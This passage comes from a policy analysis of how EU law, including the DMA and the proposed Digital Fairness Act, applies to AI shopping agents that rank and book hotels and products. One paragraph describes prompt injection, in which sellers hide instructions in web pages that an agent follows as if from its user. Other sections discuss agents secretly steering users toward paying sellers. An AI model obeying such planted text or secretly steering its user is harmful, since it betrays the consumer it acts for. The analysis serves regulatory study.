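It is less certain that designating ChatGPT's search function would also cover its shopping agent. According to Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, the DSA designation covers the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information but not the part that converses. An agent that reads hotel websites and lists three of them is doing something close to search, but one that fills in a booking form or picks from a catalog supplied by merchants is not. The Commission's reasoning about Google's sports box and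 its licensed data could also mean that ChatGPT's product listings are not part of its search engine.

#### Virtual assistants

The DMA defines a virtual assistant as software that processes demands, tasks or questions and, based on them, "provides access to other services" or controls connected devices. The wording alone seems to fit a shopping agent well, but lawmakers had Alexa and Siri in mind, and Göhsl argues that "services" here means other software.

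The main evidence is Annex E, which explains how to count a service's business users. For a virtual assistant, it counts developers who offered an application for the assistant or made an existing application accessible through it. For a browser, it also counts businesses whose websites users visited. Göhsl infers that visiting a seller's website does not give access to a "service" as the term applies to assistants. Article 6(7) supports this reading, since its duty is meant to help developers of software and devices. Göhsl argues that completing a purchase doesn't change the result, because it would be unnatural to separate the user's request from the purchase that carries it out.

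This reading is plausible, but it may no longer exclude the largest agents. OpenAI has moved checkout into retailers' apps that run within ChatGPT, and a retailer that builds such an app looks much like the developer Annex E describes. Göhsl also accepts that the answer would probably differ for a chatbot that directs users to a separate agent. Gemini now does something like this when it passes a shopper to Walmart's agent, Sparky. If these features count, the remaining obstacle is the threshold of 10,000 businesses in the EU. A search engine reaches it by indexing websites, but a virtual assistant needs that many businesses to have built something for it.

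#### Browsers

The DMA defines a web browser as a software application that lets users access and interact with web content. According to Göhsl, an agent available only as a website doesn't meet this definition because the application must run on an operating system. An installed agent comes closer, and because it acts for the user, its clicks could be treated as the user's own. Göhsl rejects this reading because a browser must enable the user to interact, whereas an agent does the interacting itself. Search engines also read websites automatically, but nobody classes them as browsers for doing so.

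The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) could cover an agent built into Chrome or Safari, because the European Commission has designated both browsers under the Act. However, the DMA's definition of ranking omits browsers, so the ban on self-preferencing would probably not apply to the agent's recommendations.

Legal scholars disagree about whether these gaps can be closed by reading the existing categories broadly or only by new legislation, according to the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a US research center. Göhsl takes the second view and proposes amendments. The broad reading has become more attractive since Göhsl wrote, mainly because agents now sign up merchants, host apps and search the web, and each of these activities brings them closer to a listed category.

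### The 2026 review and what followed

The European Commission completed its first review of the Digital Markets Act (DMA) on April 28, 2026. Its report, *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), concludes that the law remains fit for purpose and needs no revision. The Commission promises to monitor AI as a priority and to assess further whether some AI services should be designated as virtual assistants.

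According to the staff paper, many respondents on AI wanted firm enforcement of the current rules. A large number wanted changes, including a new category for generative AI, a definition of search engines that explicitly includes AI services, and wording in Article 6(5) that explicitly covers self-preferencing in relation to AI services. A smaller group, including gatekeepers and their affiliates, urged caution, arguing that competition in AI is strong and the services are still new. The Commission chose enforcement but kept the other options open, and it will consider whether it needs a market investigation under Article 19 to examine whether the law should cover new services. The staff paper notes that no company had told the Commission that it had a virtual assistant large enough to meet the thresholds.

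Parliament adopted its resolution two days later. It describes AI search and assistant tools as new gateways to information and commerce when offered "as or within" designated services, and names Google's Gemini, Apple's Siri, Meta's assistant in WhatsApp, Amazon's Rufus and Microsoft's Copilot. Parliament asks the Commission to examine whether gatekeepers use these tools to harm competition through defaults, preselection or discriminatory presentation of results, and warns that Google could turn independent merchants into "mere fulfilment channels".

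All five companies named are already gatekeepers, and ChatGPT is not on the list. Parliament also advises against reopening the DMA's scope unless enforcement gaps or major market developments clearly justify it. Its position has become more cautious since its January 2024 resolution, which asked the Commission to consider a market investigation into adding generative AI to the law. Neither resolution binds the Commission.

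The Android order followed in July and ChatGPT's designation in August. Neither made an AI agent a core platform service, because the order concerns Google's operating system and the designation falls under a different law. In September, Vermeulen and Lemoine still described a DMA designation for ChatGPT as a future possibility.

### Disclosure duties for firms of any size

A company that is not covered by the DMA may still have to explain its rankings. The platform-to-business regulation applies to intermediation services and search engines of any size. Article 5 requires an intermediation service to state in its terms the main parameters that determine ranking and why they matter more than others. A search engine must publish its main parameters in an easily accessible place. If sellers can pay for a better position, both must describe how this works and how payment affects ranking. Article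 7 also requires them to describe any different treatment they give their own goods. Companies do not have to disclose their algorithms. In November 2025, the Commission proposed repealing this regulation as part of a package to simplify EU digital law.

The regulation has the same weakness as the DMA for standalone agents because both define intermediation the same way. An agent that isn't a search engine and has no contracts with sellers doesn't have to explain its rankings to them.

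The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to label advertisements and to explain the main parameters of their recommendation systems, including any options users have to change them. Businesses with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover are exempt. Amazon's marketplace is a platform because it stores sellers' listings and shows them to the public. An agent that answers one person privately probably doesn't count as a platform. The Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine, so different duties apply to it.

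From January 2027 OpenAI will have to assess the risks of ChatGPT's search service, submit to independent audits, give researchers access to data and publish a repository of its advertisements. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the risk assessment should cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources. These duties apply only to very large services, so they will not cover a new competitor. They are timely, however, because OpenAI announced in the summer that it would let advertisers place ads in ChatGPT across Europe.

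Consumer law has the widest reach. As amended in 2019, the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans traders from including paid advertisements or paid-for higher rankings in search results without clear disclosure. The ban applies to traders of any size and does not require a contract with the seller, so it is the rule most likely to apply to a standalone agent that takes money to put a hotel first. A separate provision makes the main ranking parameters essential information when consumers can search for products from different traders. Search engines are exempt from this provision because the platform-to-business regulation already covers them. The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed in November 2026, would extend EU consumer law if Parliament and the member states adopt it.

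It is uncertain how far the ban applies to agents, because it refers to "search results" given in response to a consumer's "online search query". A list of three hotels easily fits that description, but a single room that an agent has already chosen and presents for approval fits it less well.

Whether the rules cover an agent also depends on what counts as payment. The 2019 amendment's recitals include indirect payment, such as a higher commission on each sale, but exclude general fees that are not meant to buy a better position. OpenAI's original Instant Checkout, a paid feature that also affected ranking, would have fallen somewhere between the two. OpenAI could have argued that the fee paid for a checkout service, while a competing merchant without the feature could have argued that it also helped to buy a higher place.

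## The case for extending the platform rules to agents

The gaps in the DMA matter only if shopping agents need rules of this kind. People who think they do argue that agents are becoming the way sellers reach buyers, and that their makers sell their own services or take commissions. They add that a user who sees three hotels, or just one, is unlikely to notice being steered toward the wrong one. They want the rules early because regulators need many years to reopen a market once a few companies control it. This argument rests on incentives and timing, so it could hold even if no agent had steered anyone yet.

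### The way to the customer

Six years before ChatGPT, Oxford Law Blogs' *The Rise of the Machines* (2016) warned that a "digital butler" would become people's main gateway to the web and that the company behind it could abuse that position. Its examples included Google's assistant and M, an assistant inside Facebook Messenger. Facebook closed M in 2018, and the warning looked premature for several years.

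Since mid-2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all released personal agents for ordinary users, according to Colville's *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (2026). Colville, who works at the Open Markets Institute, a research group that opposes monopolies, believes each company wants its agent to be the one place where people buy groceries, book holidays and deal with government offices. The Autorité de la concurrence describes a similar change in calmer terms in its *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026), which says that agents are becoming entry points to the internet and that some are turning into platforms where users can reach other companies' services without leaving.

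Göhsl gives the economic reason. A marketplace saves shoppers some searching, but they still have to read the listings and wonder whether a hotel's own website is cheaper. An agent could check both at once. If it does this well, it will take trade from the marketplaces, and sellers will come to depend on it as they now depend on Booking.com or Amazon. Göhsl leaves aside people's tendency to abandon an automated system after seeing it make a mistake, which could slow this shift.

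Agents still account for a small share of visits to shopping sites, and a user can run several at once. ICLE describes intense rivalry among assistants, with new models arriving quickly. Colville accepts that the risks are lower where people can easily change agents, because a company that treats its users badly will lose them. He worries that people will become locked in.

According to Bruegel's *How is the Digital Markets Act supporting AI innovation in Europe?* (2026), an assistant relies on the phone's operating system to respond to the gesture that summons it, read text on the screen and act inside apps. Most people carry one phone, so the company that controls its operating system can decide which assistants work properly, however many the user installs.

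Personal data also gives established agents an advantage. An agent that knows a user's past trips will give better answers than a newcomer, even one with better software. Tech Policy Press' *Can the Digital Markets Act Free Users' Data in the AI Age?* argues that continuous data transfer between services would solve this, since people could then use several services that all held the same information.

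The number of agents people use is a poor measure of how much sellers depend on each one. Someone with three agents on a phone may ask only one of them about a hotel in Chicago, and a hotel missing from that agent's list loses the booking.

The point about phones is a reason to make Google and Apple open their operating systems, which Article 6(7) of the DMA already does, but it doesn't show that an agent's list of hotels needs a rule. Bostoen and Krämer (2025), in *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?*, separate the risk that phone companies will shut out other firms' agents from the risk that powerful agents will become gatekeepers and steer demand. They consider the DMA well suited to the first risk, which they treat as the more immediate one. They wrote the report for CERRE, a research center. Its members Meta and Qualcomm supported the project, as did three regulators. Controlling the phone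 also isn't enough for a company's agent to succeed, and Colville himself notes that Apple is still struggling to make Siri workable.

### What the makers sell

Colville lists 29 products that Google can connect to its assistant, including Shopping, Flights, Hotels, Maps and Google Pay, and 18 that Microsoft can connect to its own. A company that makes both a shopping agent and a hotel search service has an obvious reason to send users from one to the other. The Commission found in July that Google's search engine had favored Google's own flight and lodging units.

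An agent maker with nothing of its own to sell can still charge sellers. Colville expects a dominant agent maker to demand excessive commissions, favor partners and advertisers in its answers, and help set prices based on what it knows about each person. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for the developers, platforms and advertisers whose aims an agent may serve alongside the user's.

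Companies reply that integration makes the service better, and often it does. *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI* (Bologa, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that rearranges a meeting, which may have to read an email, check a calendar and send a reply. A company that makes the assistant, the email service and the calendar can connect them more easily than an outsider can.

Supporters of the DMA answer that the law lets the owner keep the integration but requires the owner to share it. The Commission's July order on Android takes this approach. Google must open six of the 11 features to any app without certification, including microphone, camera and screen data. For the other five, which include central access to data from apps and the ability to operate them through simulated taps, Google may set objective conditions and require certification, but its own services must meet the same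 conditions. Google has appealed, but its draft terms are still due on February 1, 2027.

Sharing also creates risks. Bologa, who wants phones opened, points out that users may understand why an assistant needs to read their screen but be unable to judge whether it will keep what it reads secure. Users can also opt out of certification for a particular service, which Google warns scammers could exploit. Google has a commercial interest in saying so, but Bologa argues that regulators should test such claims and be prepared to find them correct. She suggests giving an assistant a malicious calendar invitation, or revoking its permission to read the calendar, and running the same tests on Google's own assistant.

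Similarly, for shopping, Google may build hotel search into an agent as long as it doesn't rank its own service higher for being Google's. That distinction is hard to apply. Google says that complying with the July decision made its search results much worse, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of that loss was necessary.

### Why steering is hard to see

Candelon, Andres and Manchon (2026), in *AI agents are deciding who captures the value*, compare two ways of buying a coffee machine. A shopper who searches Amazon sees sponsored listings marked in small type and can scroll past them. A shopper who sends an agent gets a short list with a sentence of explanation, and can't see the products the agent dropped or any payment that influenced the ranking.

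A study of grocery prices gives some idea of what it takes to expose a skewed shortlist. In December 2025 Consumer Reports and Groundwork Collaborative published the study, in which 437 volunteers tried to buy the same groceries through the delivery service Instacart. At one Safeway in Washington, D.C., a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Instacart said that its price tests were limited and randomized and did not use personal data, and it ended them within two weeks. A skewed shortlist would be about as hard to spot as these price differences, because each user sees only one version of it.

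Agents could also protect people from steering. Perplexity makes Comet, a browser whose agent can shop on Amazon. When Amazon sued over it, Perplexity accused the retailer of giving priority to showing people ads and influencing their purchases. An agent that ignores sponsored listings does make its user harder to steer, but whether that lasts depends on who controls the agent. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025), a machine-learning conference paper, distinguishes agents that platforms run from agents that act as the user's advocate, and argues that platform agents will worsen many of the platform economy's existing problems.

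This premise seems the best supported of the four, but it doesn't by itself justify a ban on self-preferencing. Secretly steering users toward a hotel that paid for its place harms them as much as secretly steering them toward the agent maker's own booking site, and the ban would cover only the booking site.

### Acting before the market settles

Competition cases can take a decade to produce remedies, according to a Bruegel (2026) working paper, and the Google Shopping case lasted even longer. The DMA's High-Level Group, which advises the Commission, has said that AI may open a "window of contestability" in which new companies can challenge the current leaders. Göhsl wants the DMA to apply during that period, so that today's gatekeepers cannot extend their power to agents and any new gatekeepers face the same duties. He stresses that applying the law to a service doesn't imply that the service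 is harmful.

Opponents think the window is a reason to wait. ICLE says that the leaders in AI "can hardly be characterized as" gatekeepers and that startups took the early lead in generative AI. The technology industry association CCIA wants regulators to rely on ordinary competition law (Peters 2026, *Applying the DMA to Generative AI Would Create a Dangerous 'Taxonomy Trap'*). Both think lawmakers wrote the DMA for a different kind of company.

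The DMA doesn't exempt young companies, however. Its tests concern a firm's size, its importance to businesses and how entrenched it is. The Open Markets Institute says in its newsletter that the same rules must eventually apply to new agent providers, including OpenAI. The market figures partly support both sides. Three companies dominate the market for AI agents, but two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, are newcomers that the companies controlling phones and search have so far failed to keep out.

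Supporters want the DMA to act before the market tips, which is hard to reconcile with their reassurance to critics that it spares small firms. The DMA normally applies only after a service has been large for three years, so it will often come late for a new company. Its lighter designation for firms that aren't yet entrenched offers neither of the two tools. Without a market investigation, extending the DMA would bring early action mainly against firms that are already gatekeepers. That may satisfy people whose main concern is Google or Meta, but it would do much less about OpenAI.

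### Göhsl's two amendments

Göhsl wants to open up the DMA's closed list of services, and he offers two ways to do it.

The first adds a general definition alongside the ten categories. It would cover any service that "interconnects end users and business users" and "has the capacity to affect the actions of a significant number" of them. After a market investigation, the Commission would ask whether the service could in theory be an important gateway between businesses and customers, then apply the usual gatekeeper test to see whether it is one in practice. The Commission would still designate services in the ten categories quickly. Göhsl expects more appeals under the general definition, but an appeal doesn't suspend a designation.

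This definition is very wide. A payment network also connects shoppers with businesses and can affect what they do, so nearly all exclusions would depend on the gatekeeper test. The rules would bind any agent maker that met that test, whether an existing gatekeeper like Google or a newcomer like OpenAI, but not small agents. The Commission would also have to decide how to count an agent's users, since Annex E gives a counting rule only for the listed categories.

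A bigger difficulty is that the choice-screen duty and the definition of ranking each apply only to the services they name. An agent designated under the general definition would not be among them, so lawmakers would have to amend those provisions too.

Göhsl's other route is to let the Commission add new kinds of service by delegated act, a rule that it adopts itself under powers granted in a law. Article 7 of the EU's AI Act already lets the Commission add to the list of high-risk uses of AI in this way, if a new use carries at least as much risk as those already listed. The Commission must consult interested parties and allow time to adapt. Göhsl's route would bind much the same companies as the general definition, but only after the Commission had added agents as a kind of service.

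The main legal objection is that the EU treaties allow delegated acts to change only the "non-essential" parts of a law. Göhsl answers that the Court of Justice judges whether a part is essential by its political significance, and that the burden on companies isn't decisive. He also notes that the Commission considered including this power in the DMA in 2020. It dropped the idea mainly because companies would have had less legal certainty, and its impact assessment didn't mention a conflict with the treaty. He adds that the AI Act affects far more organizations than the DMA.

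The comparison with the AI Act only partly works. Under that Act, a new high-risk use must fall within one of eight areas that lawmakers have already fixed, whereas adding a new kind of service to the DMA looks more like adding a ninth area. The choice of which services the DMA covers is also politically significant, so the Court's test may count against Göhsl's argument.

His narrower version avoids much of this. The Commission could change only the definitions of existing categories, for example by dropping the requirement that an intermediation service have contracts with its sellers. An agent that books rooms on hotels' own websites could then qualify as an intermediation service. The ban on self-preferencing would apply once the Commission designated the agent, because the definition of ranking includes intermediation services. The choice-screen duty would not apply. The change could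 also affect price comparison sites, which Göhsl says can fail the current test because they lack contracts with sellers.

All of these options need an ordinary amendment to the DMA first, and the Commission concluded in April that the law needs no revision. Göhsl admits that amending it would be slow and politically difficult, but thinks one amendment is better than reopening the law for every new kind of service.

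### Choice screens, equal ranking and open access

The DMA may not need an amendment to require a choice screen for assistants. *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?* explains that the owner of a designated operating system must show one if the Commission designates the owner's agent as a virtual assistant, browser or search engine. Google would have to show one on Android phones if Gemini were designated, and Apple on iPhones if Siri were. OpenAI has no phone operating system, so it would not have to provide a choice screen, though ChatGPT could appear on one.

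A duty of equal treatment in agents' rankings would stop Gemini from ranking Google's lodging service above comparable ones because Google owns it. The duty would have little effect on OpenAI, which doesn't run a hotel booking site or a store. Addressing commissions and paid placement in ChatGPT would require a broader rule that also bars agents from favoring their maker's business partners.

The Open Markets Institute has a different priority. Its November 2026 report, *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, argues that agents could concentrate economic and political power in a few companies. In connection with Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, the institute's newsletter proposes that large platforms that open to agents should do so on the same terms for all of them, much as telephone companies had to connect their competitors when the United States and Europe opened their telephone markets.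 Amazon could then no longer admit only its partners. The newsletter also proposes that a neutral body set security standards for agents, so that platforms could not use safety as a pretext for excluding them.

These remedies would bind Amazon and other large platforms first, and agent makers later. They deal with which sellers an agent can reach at all. The French authority's six recommendations also include interoperability and open standards (Nair, 2026, *France Just Became the First European Antitrust Authority to Target AI Agent Markets*).

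Amazon argues that a store may decide which software can access it. A US appeals court partly disagreed on August 4, 2026, when it lifted an order that had blocked Comet from Amazon's store. The court reasoned that the person using the agent "accesses" Amazon's computers. The case continues, and the ruling doesn't require Amazon to let agents in. Amazon blocked Muse in September.

*AI Neutrality* (2026), a US policy report, proposes an equal-treatment rule for companies that sell access to their AI models, modeled on net neutrality for broadband providers. OpenAI, for instance, sells its models to other developers and also runs ChatGPT on them. Under the rule, it could not favor some of those developers over others. This would give some protection to a small company that built a shopping agent on OpenAI's model, but it would not affect the order in which any agent lists hotels.

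## The case for duties owed to the user

A ban on self-preferencing doesn't cover commissions, so a hotel could still pay an agent to rank it first. The EU's Digital Markets Act doesn't bind small companies, but their agents can also steer users to worse rooms.

Another argument for regulation is that the user trusted the agent with a decision, and the agent's maker used that decision to earn money from someone else. On this view, the breach of trust is equally wrong whether the maker is Google or a two-person company, so the rule should cover every agent that acts for a consumer.

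A duty owed to the user protects the user, while the DMA also protects competing businesses. Suppose Google's agent finds two equally good rooms, one on Google's own lodging service and one on Booking.com, and always picks Google's. The user is no worse off, but Booking.com loses the sale each time. A ban on self-preferencing covers this case, but a duty owed to the user gives Booking.com no right to complain.

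### What a human agent owes

In 2004 a group of investors paid €211.5 million for the company that ran the Monte Carlo Grand Hotel. Cedar Capital Partners, a consultancy, negotiated for them, and the seller paid Cedar a €10 million fee that Cedar had not properly disclosed to the buyers. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court ruled, in *FHR European Ventures v Cedar Capital Partners*, that Cedar held the whole €10 million on trust for the buyers. They did not have to show that they would have paid less without the fee.

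Cedar had broken the duty of loyalty. In common-law countries, an agent who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, must put the principal's interests first in that matter. The agent may not profit secretly from the position, work for the other side, or use what the principal told them for anyone else's benefit. A principal can consent to a conflict of interest, but the consent counts only if the agent first discloses everything that could affect the principal's judgment. The American Law Institute's Restatement of agency law, which US courts often follow, adds that the agent must deal fairly even with consent.

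Software can't owe a legal duty, so this one would fall on the company that provides the AI agent. In the Chicago hotel search, it would forbid the company to take an undisclosed commission, or to put its own booking site ahead of a cheaper one without the user's informed consent. It would also forbid the company to let the agent tell hotels that the user will pay up to $400, which neither platform rule addresses. A hotel that learned this could raise its price to match.

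An agent that misreads a tax line and books the more expensive room has made a careless mistake, which the law treats separately from disloyalty.

It isn't clear that agent makers owe this duty today. Courts ask whether someone undertook to act for another person, and a company selling something on its own account usually hasn't. In August 2025 the UK Supreme Court held that car dealers who arranged loans for customers and took commissions from the lenders owed those customers no duty of loyalty. The dealers were pursuing their own interest in selling cars and had never promised to set it aside. One customer still won under a consumer credit law, partly because the undisclosed commission came to 55% of the total cost of the loan.

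An AI company could likewise write in its terms that it doesn't act for the user. Meta's instructions to Muse give its purpose as making the user's life better. That sounds like an undertaking, but Meta addressed the instructions to the model. A statute could settle the question for every company.

### Rules written for a human buyer

Even without a duty of loyalty, consumer law already protects people who buy online. Christoph Busch, a law professor at the University of Osnabrück, argues in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (CERRE, July 2026) that this protection rests on an unstated assumption that a human makes the purchasing decision. He cites estimates that AI agents could handle 10% to 20% of online transactions by 2030.

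Disclosure rules such as the EU's aim to show a few important facts to people with limited attention. An agent can read all of a hotel's terms, so making disclosures short and prominent does little to help it.

Consent to payment is a harder problem. Under EU law an online shopper must explicitly acknowledge an obligation to pay, usually by clicking a button that says so. In a 2022 case about a German hotel booking made through Booking.com, the Court of Justice held that only the words on the button count. When an agent books through a direct connection between computers, there is no button, and nobody has settled whether the agent can give the acknowledgment for its user. If it can't, the booking may not bind the guest. Busch concludes that complying with many of the current rules is structurally impossible for such direct transactions.

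Sellers can also manipulate the agent. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page and the model follows them as if they came from its user. EU law protects consumers against dark patterns, which are interface designs that trick or pressure people, but Busch finds no equivalent protection for an agent acting on a consumer's behalf. A duty of loyalty wouldn't fill this gap by itself, since it binds the agent's provider and not a seller that hides instructions in its web page.

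Existing rules also give little guidance on whether the consumer, the agent's provider or the seller bears the loss when an agent buys the wrong product or approves a payment it shouldn't have. Busch expects that, until the law settles this, people will hesitate to delegate purchases and companies will have little reason to offer the service.

The paper asks lawmakers for three things:

- **Settle the foundations.** Lawmakers should say whether contracts concluded through AI agents are valid and how consumer law applies to them.
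- **Put compliance into the protocols.** Companies should build information duties, consent and ways to get redress into the technical standards that agents and sellers use, so that compliance largely enforces itself.
- **Keep the rules proportionate.** An agent that needs its user's approval at every step raises different problems from one that buys alone. Busch also wants lawmakers to distinguish an agent inside a marketplace from an independent one and from one built into an operating system.

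The second request looks the most practical, because Google's UCP and OpenAI's ACP already exist and could require sellers to state a total price including tax. But relying on these protocols for compliance would give Google and OpenAI influence over how sellers meet their legal duties.

Busch accepts that early rules may misjudge a technology that is still changing, but thinks regulating too late is now the bigger danger, because the DMA and the DSA arrived after a few platforms had consolidated their markets. That argument seems stronger for a duty to users than for the DMA, because regulators can ban secret commissions for all companies without first predicting which ones will dominate.

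BEUC, the umbrella group for Europe's consumer organizations, also says in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) that current rules assume humans make the decisions. It recommends assessing how those rules apply when AI makes or alters a contract.

British regulators have so far relied on existing law. According to Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI*, the CMA has warned that people may delegate purchases in ways they can no longer easily scrutinize. It maintains that consumer law applies whether a human or an AI system acts, with fines of up to 10% of global turnover. On October 30, the CMA and three other regulators published a joint statement, DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), about how existing rules apply to personal AI agents. This approach makes clear that a company can't blame its software, but it gives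 sellers less help with how to inform a buyer that is a computer program.

### What the Commission proposed in November

In his first paper on the subject, Busch (2025) asked the European Commission to cover AI agents in its planned consumer law. Tamim (2025), in *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI*, summarizes his concern that the law could be outdated on arrival. MLex's *Regulate autonomous AI agents under EU Digital Fairness Act, research paper says* (2025) reports a further worry that companies building agents would lack legal certainty.

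The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act*, published on November 11, 2026, would repeal the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and carry over its substance, including the list of banned practices that already covers undisclosed paid rankings. As a regulation, it would apply directly, replacing 27 sets of national rules. It would bind every trader that targets consumers in the EU, wherever the trader is based. According to Dolejš's Czech account of the proposal, *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, a trader's size would matter only when an authority sets the penalty.

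Most of the Digital Fairness Act's new duties concern dark patterns, subscriptions, influencer marketing and similar practices. Articles 26 and 27 cover shopping agents and depend on a definition in Article 3. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), written by lawyers at the Irish firm William Fry, discusses all three articles.

Article 3 defines an "automated system" as software that can act and make decisions with legal effects for its user, such as entering into a contract, without needing a human to step in. The definition doesn't depend on the AI Act's definition of AI. Dolejš reports the law firm Bristows' view that it may therefore cover simple shopping tools that follow fixed rules, such as software that reorders detergent each month. A system stays within the definition even if its user approves every purchase.

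The definition covers agents that "can act". Muse and Dots can place orders, so they fit. An assistant that only lists three hotels and leaves the user to book elsewhere produces no legal effects, so it probably falls outside the definition. Its maker would still face the general bans on misleading consumers and on hiding paid rankings. Since much of what agents now do is assistance of this kind, the new articles would miss much of the steering that worries people.

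Article 26 applies to companies that offer these systems to consumers. Suppose the person who wants the Chicago room lives in Lyon and is using an agent for the first time. The user must actively choose how much freedom to give it:

- The agent asks for confirmation of every contract.
- It asks only for certain contracts, by criteria the user sets, such as a maximum price.
- It never asks, and enters into contracts by itself.

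No level of autonomy applies automatically, so the scheme works rather like a choice screen. The company must give users clear, easily accessible tools for setting the agent's parameters. Users can change their choice at any time, and the company must send them a lasting record of it. Before asking for confirmation, the agent must give the user basic information about the contract, including the price and the seller's identity. Under the recitals, people who use an agent keep their consumer rights even at the highest level of autonomy.

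Article 26(4)(b) sets a separate rule on commercial influence. When a company earns money for having its agent suggest a purchase, or has some other conflict of interest involving the seller, the agent has to tell the user so and wait for a confirmation, even if the user has told it never to ask. Legal 500 calls this a duty of loyalty "written as a product specification". An agent funded by subscriptions can buy without asking, but one funded by commissions must ask the user each time a conflict arises.

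The comparison with human agents is partly right. Human agents also need informed consent to a conflict of interest, which this clause implements as a consent screen. But a human agent's duty of loyalty also includes looking for the best deal and dealing fairly after the principal consents, and the clause requires neither.

Article 27 eases information duties when both sides of a transaction are automated, which addresses part of Busch's complaint about rules designed for screens. Article 26 does not cover financial services.

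According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a breach of any of the new duties would count as unfair in itself, so an authority would not have to show that it distorted anyone's decision. The Commission could investigate certain infringements that spread across the EU and fine companies up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

None of it is law yet, because the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, still have to negotiate the text. The rules would apply 12 months after the final version enters into force. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog considers that short, given how many websites would need redesigning. Under a timetable cited by Science Media Center Germany, the whole act would be binding by 2030 at the latest.

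The same organization collected academics' first reactions. In *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), Busch calls the rules on shopping agents especially important because they are meant to keep consumers in control of automated purchases. According to Dolejš, he has said elsewhere that the duty to inform should stop AI agents from becoming "double agents". His approval is not surprising, since the Commission's impact assessment relies on his work. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) are more reserved in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. They welcome several parts of the proposal but leave open whether it offers strong protection where AI agents are involved.

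### Three hard cases

#### The agent that discloses and still picks the paying seller

Suppose an agent finds two equally good hotel rooms in Chicago. One costs $390 for the stay, and its hotel pays the agent's provider a 10% commission. The other costs $360, and its hotel pays no commission. The agent proposes the $390 room and states that it will earn a commission, and the user taps "Allow."

The provider has apparently complied with Article 26(4)(b). The user knows about the $39 commission but not about the $360 room, and the cheaper room matters more. A human agent who didn't mention that room would have trouble claiming informed consent. The provider might break the general ban on misleading practices if its agent called the $390 room the best value, but an agent that only proposes the room has said nothing false.

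Lawmakers could close this gap with a version of Amazon's second-offer duty that requires an agent to show the best offer that pays it nothing whenever it stands to earn a commission. A regulator would still need a way to check that the agent had picked the right offer, which depends on how well outsiders can test an agent's rankings.

It is also hard to define when the agent must ask the user. If every hotel pays the same percentage, the commission gives the agent little reason to favor one over another at a similar price, yet the agent must ask every time. Meta's Muse carries no ads, but the hotel may advertise on Meta's other services. If selling ads to a merchant creates a conflict of interest, Muse would have to ask before a very large share of its purchases; if it doesn't, the rule would not cover the largest commercial relationship Meta has with sellers. Parliament and the Council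 should settle this in the text.

#### The store's own assistant

Article 26 also covers a retailer that offers its own shopping assistant, if the assistant can enter into contracts. Busch points out that a merchant's agent has an inherent incentive to steer people to the merchant's products, and that consumers may not be able to see this.

A full duty of loyalty is a poor fit for a seller's own assistant. Shoppers don't expect a shoe store clerk to recommend the shop across the street, and an assistant inside Amazon's store that suggests Amazon's own batteries is doing roughly the same job as the clerk. The car dealers' case also shows how reluctant courts are to treat a seller as the buyer's representative.

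The Commission's clause may treat the store more strictly than that. According to Legal 500, the examples in the recitals include a merchant's product preferences as well as sponsored suggestions. On that reading, a customer could let Amazon's assistant reorder batteries without asking, but the assistant would have to stop and tell the customer if it chose Amazon's own brand because Amazon prefers it. This seems reasonable, because the customer trusted the assistant with a routine purchase, and switching brands for the store's benefit isn't routine.

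Amazon's Buy for Me has a better claim to be the user's representative because it shops outside Amazon's store. Amazon earns commissions on its own marketplace, so it has a reason to keep the agent from looking outside at all. But a clause about proposed contracts doesn't cover a purchase the agent never proposed.

#### The user who approves everything

Some users will give the agent the highest level of autonomy, and the commercial-influence rule protects them because it overrides that setting. Others will ask to confirm every contract and then tap "Allow" without reading. Meta's designers worried about this habit when they limited how often Muse asks for approval.

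People in the second group have stopped looking at the screen where the disclosure would appear, but the law would still treat their tap as confirmation. The middle level may work best for them, since a user who lets the agent buy anything under €50 sees fewer requests and may read the ones that remain. However, commissioned purchases would still require confirmation at any price, so an agent that earns commissions on most sales would bring back the habit of confirming without reading.

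Users who approve everything are exposed to unpaid biases as well as paid influence. An agent might prefer famous hotel chains because its training data mentions them often. The user may pay more as a result, but Article 26(4)(b) doesn't apply because no one pays for that preference and the provider gains nothing from it.

### Who has to do the work

The case of the habitual approver points to a wider objection to the proposal. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser to the digital rights network European Digital Rights (EDRi), argues that it makes people too responsible for protecting themselves from practices that companies design, test and profit from. She sets aside the rules on AI agents, which she says deserve their own analysis. Her main example is Article 17, on addictive features such as autoplay and endless scrolling.

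That article mostly requires companies to provide an off switch. The Commission considered requiring them to turn such features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly because it could disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Yet 58% of the consultation respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted people to opt in. Domínguez de Olazábal expects a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made the consent process difficult and public frustration then became an argument for weaker privacy law.

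Her objection applies fairly easily to shopping agents, because Article 26 also relies on settings, notices and confirmations that a user in a hurry has to make sense of.

Supporters can reasonably answer that Article 26 requires the user to choose before the agent does anything, so a company's preferred setting doesn't stay in place just because the user hasn't found how to change it. The commercial-influence rule also limits what the agent may do, whereas a cookie banner lets a website collect the same data once the visitor gives in. Providers can't offer fully automatic buying for purchases that earn them a commission, so they have a reason to give up commissions if people want agents that shop unprompted.

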